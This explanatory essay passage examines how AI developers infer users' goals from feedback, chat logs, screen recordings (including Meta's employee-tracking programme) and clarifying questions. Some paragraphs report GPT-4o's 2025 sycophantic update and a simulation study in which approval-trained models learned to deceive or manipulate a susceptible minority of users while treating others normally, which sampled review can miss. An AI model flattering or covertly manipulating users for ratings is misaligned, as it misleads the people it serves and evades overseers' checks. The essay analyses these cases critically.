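A model trained on this reward learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that a new autocomplete model trained on acceptances and rejections made fewer suggestions, and that users accepted a larger share of them. These are the company's own measurements. Because they are close to what the training rewards, they are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that anyone wrote better software.

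Programmers sometimes accept ten lines of suggested code because they want the first one, then delete the other nine. They may also reject a correct suggestion because they have nearly finished typing it. A tool can catch the first case by checking whether the code is still there an hour later. But code with a hidden bug can stay in a file for months, so a tool that relies on acceptance and this later check would count the suggestion as a success.

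### Models that imitate the user

Developers can also use chat logs to train a model to act as the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict what the person typed, including when they stopped typing. Developers want such models because testing an assistant on real people is slow, and the usual substitute, an assistant told to act like a user, behaves oddly.

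In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 61% of the time, compared with about 6% for the larger version of UserLM. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation when the real person had, while UserLM predicted these endings fairly well.

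The researchers then had simulated users ask GPT-4o to solve 65 maths and programming tasks. GPT-4o's average score was 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM gave information at a less regular pace, phrased the same request in more varied ways, and added demands that weren't in the original task, such as a particular name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands. Real users add demands too, but some of the drop may come from these demands making the tasks harder, rather than from the assistant misunderstanding an ordinary person. No real users attempted the tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to the one GPT-4o would get with them.

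UserLM's developers give it an "intent" at the start of each conversation. GPT-4o wrote these intents by reading finished WildChat conversations and summarising each user's apparent goal. The users never stated the intents themselves, so the summaries may not match what they wanted. If the tenant with the dripping tap really wanted the landlord to pay for a plumber, and asked about washers only to sound informed, GPT-4o would probably write that the tenant wanted to repair a tap. UserLM would then learn to talk like someone with that goal.

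UserLM's endings have a similar limitation. Naous and colleagues assume that a conversation has often run its course when it ends, and they note that people typically leave without giving feedback. A model can learn to stop after the message where most people stop without learning whether they stopped because their problem was solved. UserLM is useful for exposing an assistant to vague and impatient requests, but developers can't use it to determine whether the assistant met a goal that the original log didn't record.

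### When approval becomes the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together made the model too flattering. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

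Training can start to favor flattery without anyone rewarding it on purpose. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.4. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.5, even though the replies and users' ratings of them haven't changed.

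OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. The new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a launch specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI relied on the positive numbers. It later called this the wrong decision. Its accounts don't separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes, so ratings alone may not have caused the problem. Still, the episode shows that ratings and a short user trial can both favour a model that the company and many of its users dislike within days. OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

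Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme version in simulation. They trained language models to get as much approval as possible from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only a small minority of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally.

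Simulated users may be easier to manipulate or recognise than real people, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in a product. But the mechanism requires only a reward for approval and some clue in the conversation about who will give it. The manipulation is also hard to detect. If a model treats 98 users out of 100 well and manipulates the other two into giving it top ratings, its average rating goes up, and a reviewer who reads ten randomly chosen conversations has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

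## Can recordings of computer work show an agent what people are trying to do?

Chat logs cover only the parts of a job that people discuss with an assistant, while a recording of someone's computer can cover almost everything they do on it. Suppose an employee at a letting agency reads a tenant's email about a dripping tap. She opens the agency's repairs program, selects "Plumbing, not urgent" from a dropdown menu, picks the second of three plumbers, pastes in the tenant's address and presses Save. Monitoring software could log every click and keystroke, and an agent could learn to repeat those steps. The agent would be more useful if it also knew what she wanted to achieve, because then it could adapt when the usual steps don't work.

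### Learning actions from video

Behavioural cloning, the copying of recorded actions, works by minimising

loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ).

Here sₜ is what was on the screen at step t, often together with the last few steps, and aₜ is what the employee did next. This is the pretraining loss with actions in place of tokens, so training makes each of the employee's clicks, including any accidental ones, more probable in the situation where she made it.

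Even an agent that copies an employee well can fail at long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A mistake may also take it to a screen that isn't in the recordings, because the employee never made that mistake, and the agent's next guess will then probably be worse.

The formula needs a record of the actions, which ordinary video doesn't contain. In a software tutorial on YouTube, an address may appear in a box with no sign of whether the presenter typed it or pasted it. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, dealt with this problem in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things:

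1. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements along with the picture.
2. The team used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at the video before and after a given moment and works out what the player did in between.
3. That model labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web with keystrokes and mouse movements.
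4. The team then trained a second model on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

A fairly small labelled set was enough because recognising an action is easier than predicting one. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the inventory key. The second model isn't given later frames, so it has to learn when a player would want to open the inventory.

The cloned model could chop down trees, turn the wood into planks and make a crafting table. Making a diamond pickaxe takes a good human player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. To get the model to make one, the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the items a player needs along the way. The same reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing with a model that hadn't learned from the videos. So the model learned useful skills from the videos, but the researchers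 supplied the goal. Players in the videos had different goals, and the cloned model had learned to do what players typically do next.

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to office software, extracting about 1.5 million actions from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. A model trained on these actions and then on ordinary demonstrations completed 15.8% of the tasks in a standard test of computer use, compared with 9.3% for one trained only on the demonstrations. Both scores were low even for 2025, but the improvement suggests that unlabelled video helps outside games too.

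*OpenCUA* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) is more informative about goals. The researchers recorded people doing about 22,600 computer tasks and found that training an agent on the actions alone helped little. Training worked much better when a language model wrote out reasoning for each step and the agent learned to produce both the reasoning and the action. So agents seem to benefit from reasons, but these were a model's guesses about why someone had clicked. The guesses were also easier to make than they would be for everyday work, because each recording came with a description of the task.

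### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta started recording how its employees use their computers with a tool called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Paul and Horwitz (2026) reported the plan for Reuters on 21 April, from internal memos. MCI captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in approved work apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen for context. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* lists Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VS Code and Meta's own AI assistant among the approved apps. MCI covered full-time and contract staff in the US, on their work computers but not their phones.

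According to Meta's memos, its models still had trouble with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson quoted in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) said that agents for everyday tasks on computers need "real examples of how people actually use them". Unlike web text, such examples aren't available in bulk. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI lab, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* that no pool of valuable agent data already existed.

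Other companies were looking for workplace data too. Roytburg mentions reports that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs. Finished files like these don't show the steps someone took to produce them, which is mostly what MCI recorded.

A developer could also generate artificial practice data. Kayne McGladrey, a security specialist quoted in TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*, argues that such data lacks people's unpredictable reactions to unexpected events, such as a window moving. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements.

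Employees objected immediately. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told them they couldn't opt out on a work laptop. When some worried about Gmail, he suggested they might not want to check personal email on it. He also said the project had completed a privacy review. Employees disputed this in a petition against MCI. According to its opening, reposted online by zeroonetwothree in *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, they asked what reviews had taken place and didn't receive a completed one.

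In May, leaflets calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" turned up in meeting rooms and toilets and near vending machines at several US offices, as TNW (2026) reports. Some of Meta's British staff began a union drive. The company was also cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and many employees feared they were training their replacements.

On 29 May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that MCI collected more than Meta had first described. It collected data from more than 200 apps and websites, and some employees complained that it had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days. Meta also told staff outside the US that MCI would capture any message they sent to an American colleague who had the tool switched on.

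One employee analysed MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and others repeated the analysis. She found that MCI was also getting code changes, web addresses and copied text from Meta's existing security software, and storing them unencrypted. With this data, she wrote, Meta could build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". That model would include which menu to open, what to choose from it and where to paste the result. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't answer questions about the details.

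If her account of the logs is right, they would show more about people's goals than clicks alone would. For example, the log would include the tenant's email, which explains why the letting agent opened the repairs program. But her claim is mainly about predicting a worker's next step, and a model could do that well without learning what the work was for.

According to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption in early June. By then more than 1,500 people had signed the petition. Employees were supposed to use the pauses for sensitive tasks, so an agent trained on the remaining recordings would have few examples of someone handling a medical form or a colleague's complaint, where it might need the most guidance.

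A Meta engineer then found that people across the company could open data collected through MCI, including private conversations. Meta had suspended the programme by 22 June, when Washenko (2026) reported the decision in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. A spokesperson quoted in the University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* said the company had no indication so far that employees had improperly accessed the data.

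The law depends on where the person works. American employers can generally monitor company computers, though California, Connecticut and Delaware require written notice, according to TechTarget. US labour law protects employees who organise to improve their working conditions, and both the leaflets and the petition cited it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and regulators rarely regard an employee's consent as freely given. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor quoted in The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, thinks a programme like MCI would probably break the GDPR if it ran in Europe.

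Meta didn't install MCI in Europe, but the messages from European staff raise the same issue. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that employees wrote them to do their jobs, and that putting them into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. European law also gives people a right to have their data deleted, but Meta said it couldn't look up or delete an individual's MCI data because it had separated the data from details that identify employees. It told the Irish regulator that neither EU employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". That statement may not deserve much weight, since MCI was designed to take snapshots of the screen.

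MCI was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. Meta had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained a model on them, so there is no public evidence that they improved its agents.

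As part of a wider plan, Meta had considered shrinking some teams by up to 60% and giving much of their work to agents, according to a Reuters investigation from August summarised in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026). Employees revolted, and the productivity gains were disappointing.

### Learning from interventions

Bosworth had described what he wanted from the data in a memo sent just before the announcement. He wrote that agents would do most of the work and that "our role is to direct, review and help them improve", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meet Mark Zuckerberg’s Right-Hand Man Who’s Unleashing AI at Meta*. IBTimes Australia's *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes* adds that the agents would learn to recognise where people had stepped in and do better next time.

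Interventions are good training data because they occur in situations the agent's own actions led to. Suppose an agent at the letting agency sorts the tenant's email under "Electrical", and the employee takes over and changes it to "Plumbing". Recordings of her own work would never show how to recover from that mistake, because she doesn't make it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described a systematic version of this idea in 2011. In their method, the learner acts, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the answers are added to the training data.

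An employee at work isn't answering such questions about every step. She steps in when she notices something and thinks it's worth her time. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, of which 10 are wrong. She catches 6 of the mistakes, and also takes over at 4 steps that were fine, perhaps because she was in a hurry or prefers to do things her own way:

| | She steps in | She leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
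| Agent was wrong | 6 | 4 |
| Agent was right | 4 | 86 |

If the developer treats every intervention as a correction, 4 of the 10 corrections are misleading. If it treats everything else as approval, the agent also learns to repeat 4 mistakes, which are probably the hardest ones to spot. People may check less carefully as agents improve, so they could miss a larger share of the mistakes. Bosworth also wrote that people would soon not need to be "in the loop on some tasks at all". Those tasks would produce no interventions.

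An intervention reveals more about a person's goal than a click on a search result does, because it shows that they preferred their own action to the agent's at that moment. But it doesn't show why. If the employee replaces the agent's choice of plumber, she may want someone cheaper, someone faster or someone who speaks the tenant's language. An agent that misreads her reason may choose badly again on the next job.

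### Copying the wrong cue

The letting agent's original recording has the same problem. It doesn't show that she picked the second plumber because she remembered, without looking it up, that the first had failed to turn up the month before. She ruled out the third because a colleague had mentioned in the corridor that he was about to retire. She chose "not urgent" because she had rung the tenant before pressing Save and checked that the water wasn't reaching the electrics. The recording also doesn't show that the plumber came two days later and fitted the wrong washer.

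None of this is in the log of those 40 seconds. If the tenant sends an angry email the following week, a developer could in principle link it to the booking, but if the tenant gives up complaining, the recording looks the same as one of a booking that led to a successful repair. A model trained on the recording can only use what was on the screen to predict her choices, so it might learn to pick the second name on the list.

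*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how a model that imitates people can go wrong even when the right cue is in view. In its example, a model learns to drive from recordings of the view through the windscreen and of the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver in the recordings is nearly always braking when the light is on, so the model learns to brake when it sees the light. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until it brakes. A model that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to use the pedestrian as its cue to brake.

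Office software has many indicators that show what the user is already doing. Some programs, for example, show a scroll bar only while the user is scrolling. Suppose an employee takes 100 actions, and 20 of them are scrolling, in two unbroken runs of ten. A model that scrolls only when the bar is visible would correctly predict whether she scrolls 96 times out of 100, missing only when she starts or stops. On its own, the model would never start scrolling, so it would never find anything further down the page. The developer couldn't tell this from its 96% accuracy on the recordings.

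The researchers tested this on video games and simulated robots by adding the expert's previous action to the copiers' input. The copiers then performed worse when acting on their own. More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, because the misleading cue predicts the action just as well in all of them.

De Haan and colleagues trained a model that could act on many combinations of cues, then found out which combination was right. They either asked the expert what to do in selected situations or had the model try each combination and kept the one that scored best. Employees who intervene could do some of the expert's job. Testing the combinations requires a score, which a game provides automatically, but after a tap repair someone would have to check whether the tap still drips.

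Solving causal confusion would let an agent learn what triggers each action. It could learn perfectly, for example, that the employee books a plumber when a tenant reports a leak. But that rule wouldn't reveal whether she cares most about the tenant's comfort, the landlord's costs or clearing her inbox by five, and each priority would lead to a different decision when no plumber is free until Thursday.

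### Inferring motives from screenshots

Some researchers therefore try to infer people's reasons directly. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system that reads screenshots and other records, writes statements about the user in ordinary language, and gives each one a level of confidence. For example, it might infer from a conversation with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them.

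Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) want to infer why people do what they do. In *Behavior Latticing*, they argue that such methods mostly describe what people do, and so run into the inversion problem. Their example is a student who has ChatGPT do her homework. An assistant that learns from this behaviour will offer to do more homework, although she may want to learn the subject but have too many commitments.

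Their method builds up an explanation in layers:

1. Software takes screenshots when the person types or clicks, and a model turns them into factual observations, such as "She rejected the rewrite as too pretentious".
2. A second model looks at all the observations from one day, and groups those that form a pattern or seem to conflict. For each group, it writes an "insight", which is a guess at the motive.
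3. The same model then groups the insights from different days and writes broader ones, noting where each applies and which evidence supports it.

The researchers call the result a lattice because one observation can support several insights. For example, an afternoon spent on administrative tasks suggests that someone takes on too much if they also volunteer for extra work in the lab, but it suggests "productive procrastination" if they also have a pile of unfinished urgent tasks. This lets the system connect events that a search for similar events would miss. However, the evidence for a motive can be weak, since the same afternoon fits two quite different ones.

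To test the method, Zhao and colleagues recorded nine people's screens for at least four days. Each person then rated equal numbers of statements from the lattice and from a General User Model, 174 ratings in all. The scale ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree):

| Question | Behaviour lattice | General User Model |
|---|---|---|
| Does this reveal something important about who I am, not just what I do? ("depth") | 1.17 | −0.37 |
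| Is this statement about me accurate? | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth is large and statistically significant, but the question makes it partly predictable. One statement from the General User Model was that a participant used tomatotimers.com to time his work sessions, which was unlikely to score well as a description of who he is. The lattice's statement about the same person was that he often turned to productivity tools only after tasks had piled up.

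Measured accuracy was 0.42 points lower for the deeper insights, but Zhao and colleagues say the added depth came "without sacrificing accuracy" because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). With only nine participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The reported test implies a 95% range from about 0.9 points worse to 0.05 points better, so accuracy could be substantially worse but hardly any better. The researchers expected some loss, since interpreting behaviour is riskier than describing it.

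The accuracy ratings also mean different things for the two methods. A person knows whether they use a certain website, so their agreement is good evidence, but they may not know why they put off difficult tasks. People also tend to accept flattering or very general descriptions of themselves. In a 1949 experiment, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality profile but told them each profile was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

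Some of the lattice's insights were probably general enough for Forer's students to have accepted them as descriptions of themselves. One said that a participant pursued several commitments without a single clear focus, which is true of many people. Researchers could test for this by showing participants a mix of insights about themselves and insights about someone else. If participants rated both about equally accurate, their agreement would be weak evidence that the system had understood them. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because a person may reject an unflattering insight that is true.

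One of the system's insights described something that a participant had regularly discussed with their spouse. This is better evidence than a rating because the participant had reached the same conclusion before the system suggested it. Another participant knew that he checked Instagram likes, competitive coding rankings and his peers' salaries, but hadn't connected these habits until an insight suggested that he judged himself by external measures. That connection may be right, but it could also be an appealing story about three ordinary habits.

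A stricter test of an inferred motive is whether knowing it makes it easier to help the person. Zhao and colleagues tried this with 12 new participants and an agent called Dawn. The researchers used the first three days of recordings to infer insights and the last day to find tasks. For each of 35 tasks, participants rated two actions proposed by Dawn and two proposed by an agent that knew about the task but not about the person's motives. For a PhD student preparing a presentation, the other agent offered to draft an outline. Dawn had inferred that she used AI to cope with gaps in her knowledge, so it offered to simulate her committee's questions.

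On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave Dawn's proposals 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs and the ordinary agent's 3.84, a statistically significant difference. Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These ratings are stronger evidence than agreement with a description, because people were judging whether they wanted the help. But the ordinary agent also lacked the General User Model's statements, so some of Dawn's advantage may come from having any personal information at all. People also rated most actions before any agent had carried them out. The agents completed 72% of the actions they attempted, and participants rated the quality slightly below the middle of the scale.

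The participants had volunteered, and the researchers showed nearly all of them what the system had inferred. An employer that ran the same method on its staff would get guesses about who procrastinates or feels insecure, and Zhao and colleagues name surveillance as a clear risk. Meta said it had separated MCI's data from employees' identities. If that also made it impossible to link one person's data across days, it would protect employees from this kind of inference, but an agent couldn't use the data to learn any particular employee's goals.

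One participant also thought the system's insights about her were skewed because it had observed her only during spring break. The system treated another participant's time cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research, and he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time but didn't think this was a problem, which the system could have found out by asking him.

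## Does asking users work better than watching them?

The participant could have answered a question about his cooking in a few seconds. But an assistant that checked every guess would soon annoy its user, so developers need a way to decide when a question is worth the interruption.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a tenant tells an assistant to send the landlord "the letter about the tap". There are two such letters, and the assistant is 60% sure which one the tenant means. Sending the wrong one costs the tenant ten minutes of apologising and resending. Answering a question costs one minute. The average costs are

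guessing: 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes

asking: 1 minute

so asking saves three minutes. With confidence c, guessing costs 10 × (1 − c) minutes on average, which comes to one minute when c is 0.9. Above 90% confidence, the assistant should just send the likelier letter. More generally, it should ask if

c < 1 − (cost of the question ÷ cost of a mistake).

If the assistant only has to display the letter, a one-minute question is never worth asking, because the tenant can close the wrong letter in seconds. If the assistant is about to delete a letter that would take 1,000 minutes to replace, it should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure it has the right one.

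This assumes that the tenant's answer always leads to the right letter. If it still leads to the wrong one one time in ten, asking takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 minutes and is worthwhile only below 80% confidence.

### Assistance games

People who know that a system is trying to help will often go out of their way to make themselves understood, without being asked. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this mathematically as a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive exactly the same reward. The reward depends on a number θ that the person knows and the robot doesn't. Each player sees what the other does, and the robot updates its beliefs about θ as they go. Because they share the reward, both gain when the robot learns what the person wants, so the person has a reason to teach it.

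In one of the paper's examples, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assumes the person will simply make whatever they like best.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more:

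| The person makes | Worth | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each and gains about 4. The same choice is best whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that behaving as you would alone isn't always the best way to show a robot what you want. They also used 500 different sets of rewards to simulate a robot that learned to move around a grid. It made better decisions after demonstrations chosen to teach it than after ones that collected as much reward as possible.

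People recorded in byproduct data had no reason to give up even that 0.02. The letting agent whose screen was recorded was booking a repair, so she picked the second plumber without explaining why. If she had been training a new colleague, she would probably have mentioned that the first plumber hadn't turned up.

The same action can therefore mean different things depending on whether the person was addressing the system. Someone who makes two staples while working alone may have a θ of 0.49. Someone who makes two staples to teach the robot must have a θ below about 0.45, because otherwise they would have made one of each. A system that assumes the actions in an old log were meant as messages will infer more from them than they support.

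The model assumes that the person knows θ and that θ never changes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games and drops the assumption that the person acts rationally. It still assumes that the person fully knows the reward function, but many people shopping for a tap don't know which one they want.

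Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners also applies to asking users, because answering a question is behaviour too. A developer who relies on questions has to assume that people mostly try to answer truthfully, which is easier to accept than the assumption that they meant every click.

### Five minutes of questions from GPT-4

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested how well a language model could interview real people. They recruited 388 participants and gave each of them one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Each participant had up to five minutes to convey their views in one of these ways:

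- Some wrote a paragraph describing their preferences.
- Some answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4.
- Some answered its open-ended questions.
- Some judged examples that GPT-4 made up, such as an imaginary article about yoga and mental health.
- For articles only, two further groups said whether they would read a series of real ones.

Afterwards, everyone judged a new set of cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. The researchers scored GPT-4 on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, and on how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes.

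The interviews worked better than the written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions worked better for all three subjects, although the difference for the bread question could be due to chance. For articles, the interviews also worked better than having people label real articles, especially when the questions were open-ended. A label doesn't show why someone likes an article. Someone who likes one about tennis may follow the professional game or may want to improve their own serve, and a single question can find out which. Participants generally found the interviews no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier.

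Labelling an article was the task in the experiment most similar to clicking on one, but the participants knew they were teaching a system. The study therefore shows that some ways of asking users work better than others, and doesn't compare asking them with watching them. It also had only 19 to 31 people for each combination of method and subject.

The email results show why a follow-up question can help. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. GPT-4 did slightly worse on this subject with participants' paragraphs than with no information about the people who wrote them, though Li and colleagues say this may be noise. People evidently find it easier to judge a particular address than to state their rule.

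The researchers also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of interviewed participants who said yes with the share among those who had written a paragraph, and found no consistent difference. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. If the interview pushed five people towards yes and five towards no, the shares would stay the same. The people who wrote paragraphs had also just spent several minutes thinking about their preferences, so the comparison didn't include a group that hadn't.

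### How much models find out

GPT-4 had instructions to ask questions. Without such instructions, models seem to ask too few. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with trip planning. GPT-4o played a traveller who needs, for example, a flight and a hotel and has two to four hidden preferences about each. The model under test has 20 turns to search for options, talk to the traveller and choose. The traveller reveals a preference if the model asks a relevant question, or if the conversation has made no progress for several turns.

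The researchers ran two versions of the test. In the main one, the model could choose only one option for each flight, hotel or other booking. In the other, it could submit several, and the best one counted.

| Model | Preferences found by asking (one option) | Bookings with a correct option (one option) | Preferences found by asking (several options) | Bookings with a correct option (several options) |
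|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 36% | 13% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 33% | 29% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 32% | 31% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 21% | 17% | 37% |

Even the best models found less than a third of the traveller's preferences by asking. Many of their attempts were also poorly targeted. In the main version, only 28% of GPT-4o's messages to the traveller drew out a preference.

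When GPT-4o could submit several options, it uncovered roughly half as much information as before but got twice as many bookings right, presumably because a longer list covered more possibilities. The benchmark scores this as if the traveller could pick the best option without effort. Giving a real person a list of six hotels amounts to asking them another question, and they would have to read about all six to answer it.

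The simulated traveller also states its preferences indirectly. If its preference is for a direct flight, it mentions a packed schedule and says it likes to keep travel time short. Many real customers would just say "direct flights only", so the benchmark may underestimate how much models would learn from them. On the other hand, GPT-4o, which plays the traveller, keeps answering questions without losing patience, and its preferences stay fixed throughout, which may make the task easier than it would be with real people. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are better evidence of a weakness in that generation than of what current systems can do.

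Newer work trains agents directly to choose between asking and acting. *EAU* (2026), which trains agents to work with users, includes a test in which the opening request always leaves something out. Another of its tests, τ²-bench, uses simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company, who have to carry out some steps that the agent can't. The agent succeeds only if the final situation matches the target and the customer has received all the necessary information. This standard is stricter than customer satisfaction, but the researchers can apply it only because they decided in advance what the customer wanted.

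### Training a model to ask

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, blame the shortage of questions on the way developers train models. The usual training scores each reply by itself. A clarifying question doesn't contain an answer, so it tends to score worse than a confident guess, even if the guess leads to five more messages of corrections. Their method scores a reply by what happens next:

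reward for a reply = average over likely continuations of (task success + engagement − length penalty).

To estimate this, another model (GPT-4o-mini) plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. Task success is judged against a reference solution, a language model rates engagement, and a penalty grows with how much the user has to read and write. Training then favours replies that lead to conversations that score well on these measures. In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. The original model also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request, while the trained model first checks what the user needs.

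The researchers trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the original, and with a version that had instructions to ask questions. These are the results with simulated users:

| Task | Original | Told to ask | Trained to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |

The abstract reports that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% relative to the better of the two untrained versions. In absolute terms, the trained model solved 4 more maths problems in every 100 and wrote 2 more working programs. The abstract also reports a 46.3% improvement in "interactivity", but this is less informative because the training rewarded something very similar.

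Wu and colleagues then tested the models with 201 real people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. About 57% of those using the trained model rated their document very good, compared with 39% for the original. People took longest with the version that had only been told to ask questions, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over."

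This study is the best evidence here that real people benefit from an assistant that asks. But the researchers paid participants $10 each to write on a topic from a fixed list and required them to continue for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether someone writing to their landlord would give up after the second question.

The trained model also asks when it shouldn't. The researchers gave it a set of questions that people had labelled as clear or ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. If asking about an ambiguous request saves three minutes on average, as with the two letters, and a needless question wastes one, the trained model's extra questions save time overall only when more than about 17% of requests are ambiguous. GPT-4o would be the better assistant for someone who writes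 very precise requests.

### When answers mislead

Asking users still leaves the problem of deciding which of their preferences count. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that how people are asked strongly influences their answers. People may choose differently when the same options are presented as losses instead of gains. An assistant could ask the tenant whether they would like to save £80 by changing the washer themselves, or whether they would risk a flooded kitchen to avoid a plumber's bill. These two questions about the same repair would probably get different answers.

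It also matters when the tenant is asked, since they may give one answer at eleven at night and another the next morning. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether the right answer is the latest one, an average over the past week or something else, and find no decisive reason to prefer any of these.

Most of their paper is an invented conversation between executives at a technology company. One wants to ask users, at random moments, whether they are doing what they most want to do. Another wants to ask them later what they regret. A third replies that regret is a poor guide, since people might have regretted the alternative even more. The conversation shows that every way of asking relies on some view of what is good for people, though it isn't evidence about how users behave. The researchers suggest letting users choose how a system infers their preferences. That would suit the people who care, but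 few people use the controls that platforms already give them, so nearly everyone else would still get the default.

Zhao and colleagues favor inferring motives from screen recordings over asking about them, because describing your needs for every task takes effort and people often struggle to do it even when asked. The researchers accept that questions work well when a system is very uncertain and can't infer the answer. They object mainly to asking about motives. The tenant can easily say which letter they meant, but may not have a good answer when asked why they have put off the repair for a month.

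That seems right, but it doesn't make the system's own guess any better. A person who can't say why they do something also can't reliably confirm someone else's explanation. A developer can often avoid the problem by asking about the decision instead of the motive. For example, asking "Shall I book a plumber for Thursday?" is useful even if no one understands the delay.

### Helping people reflect

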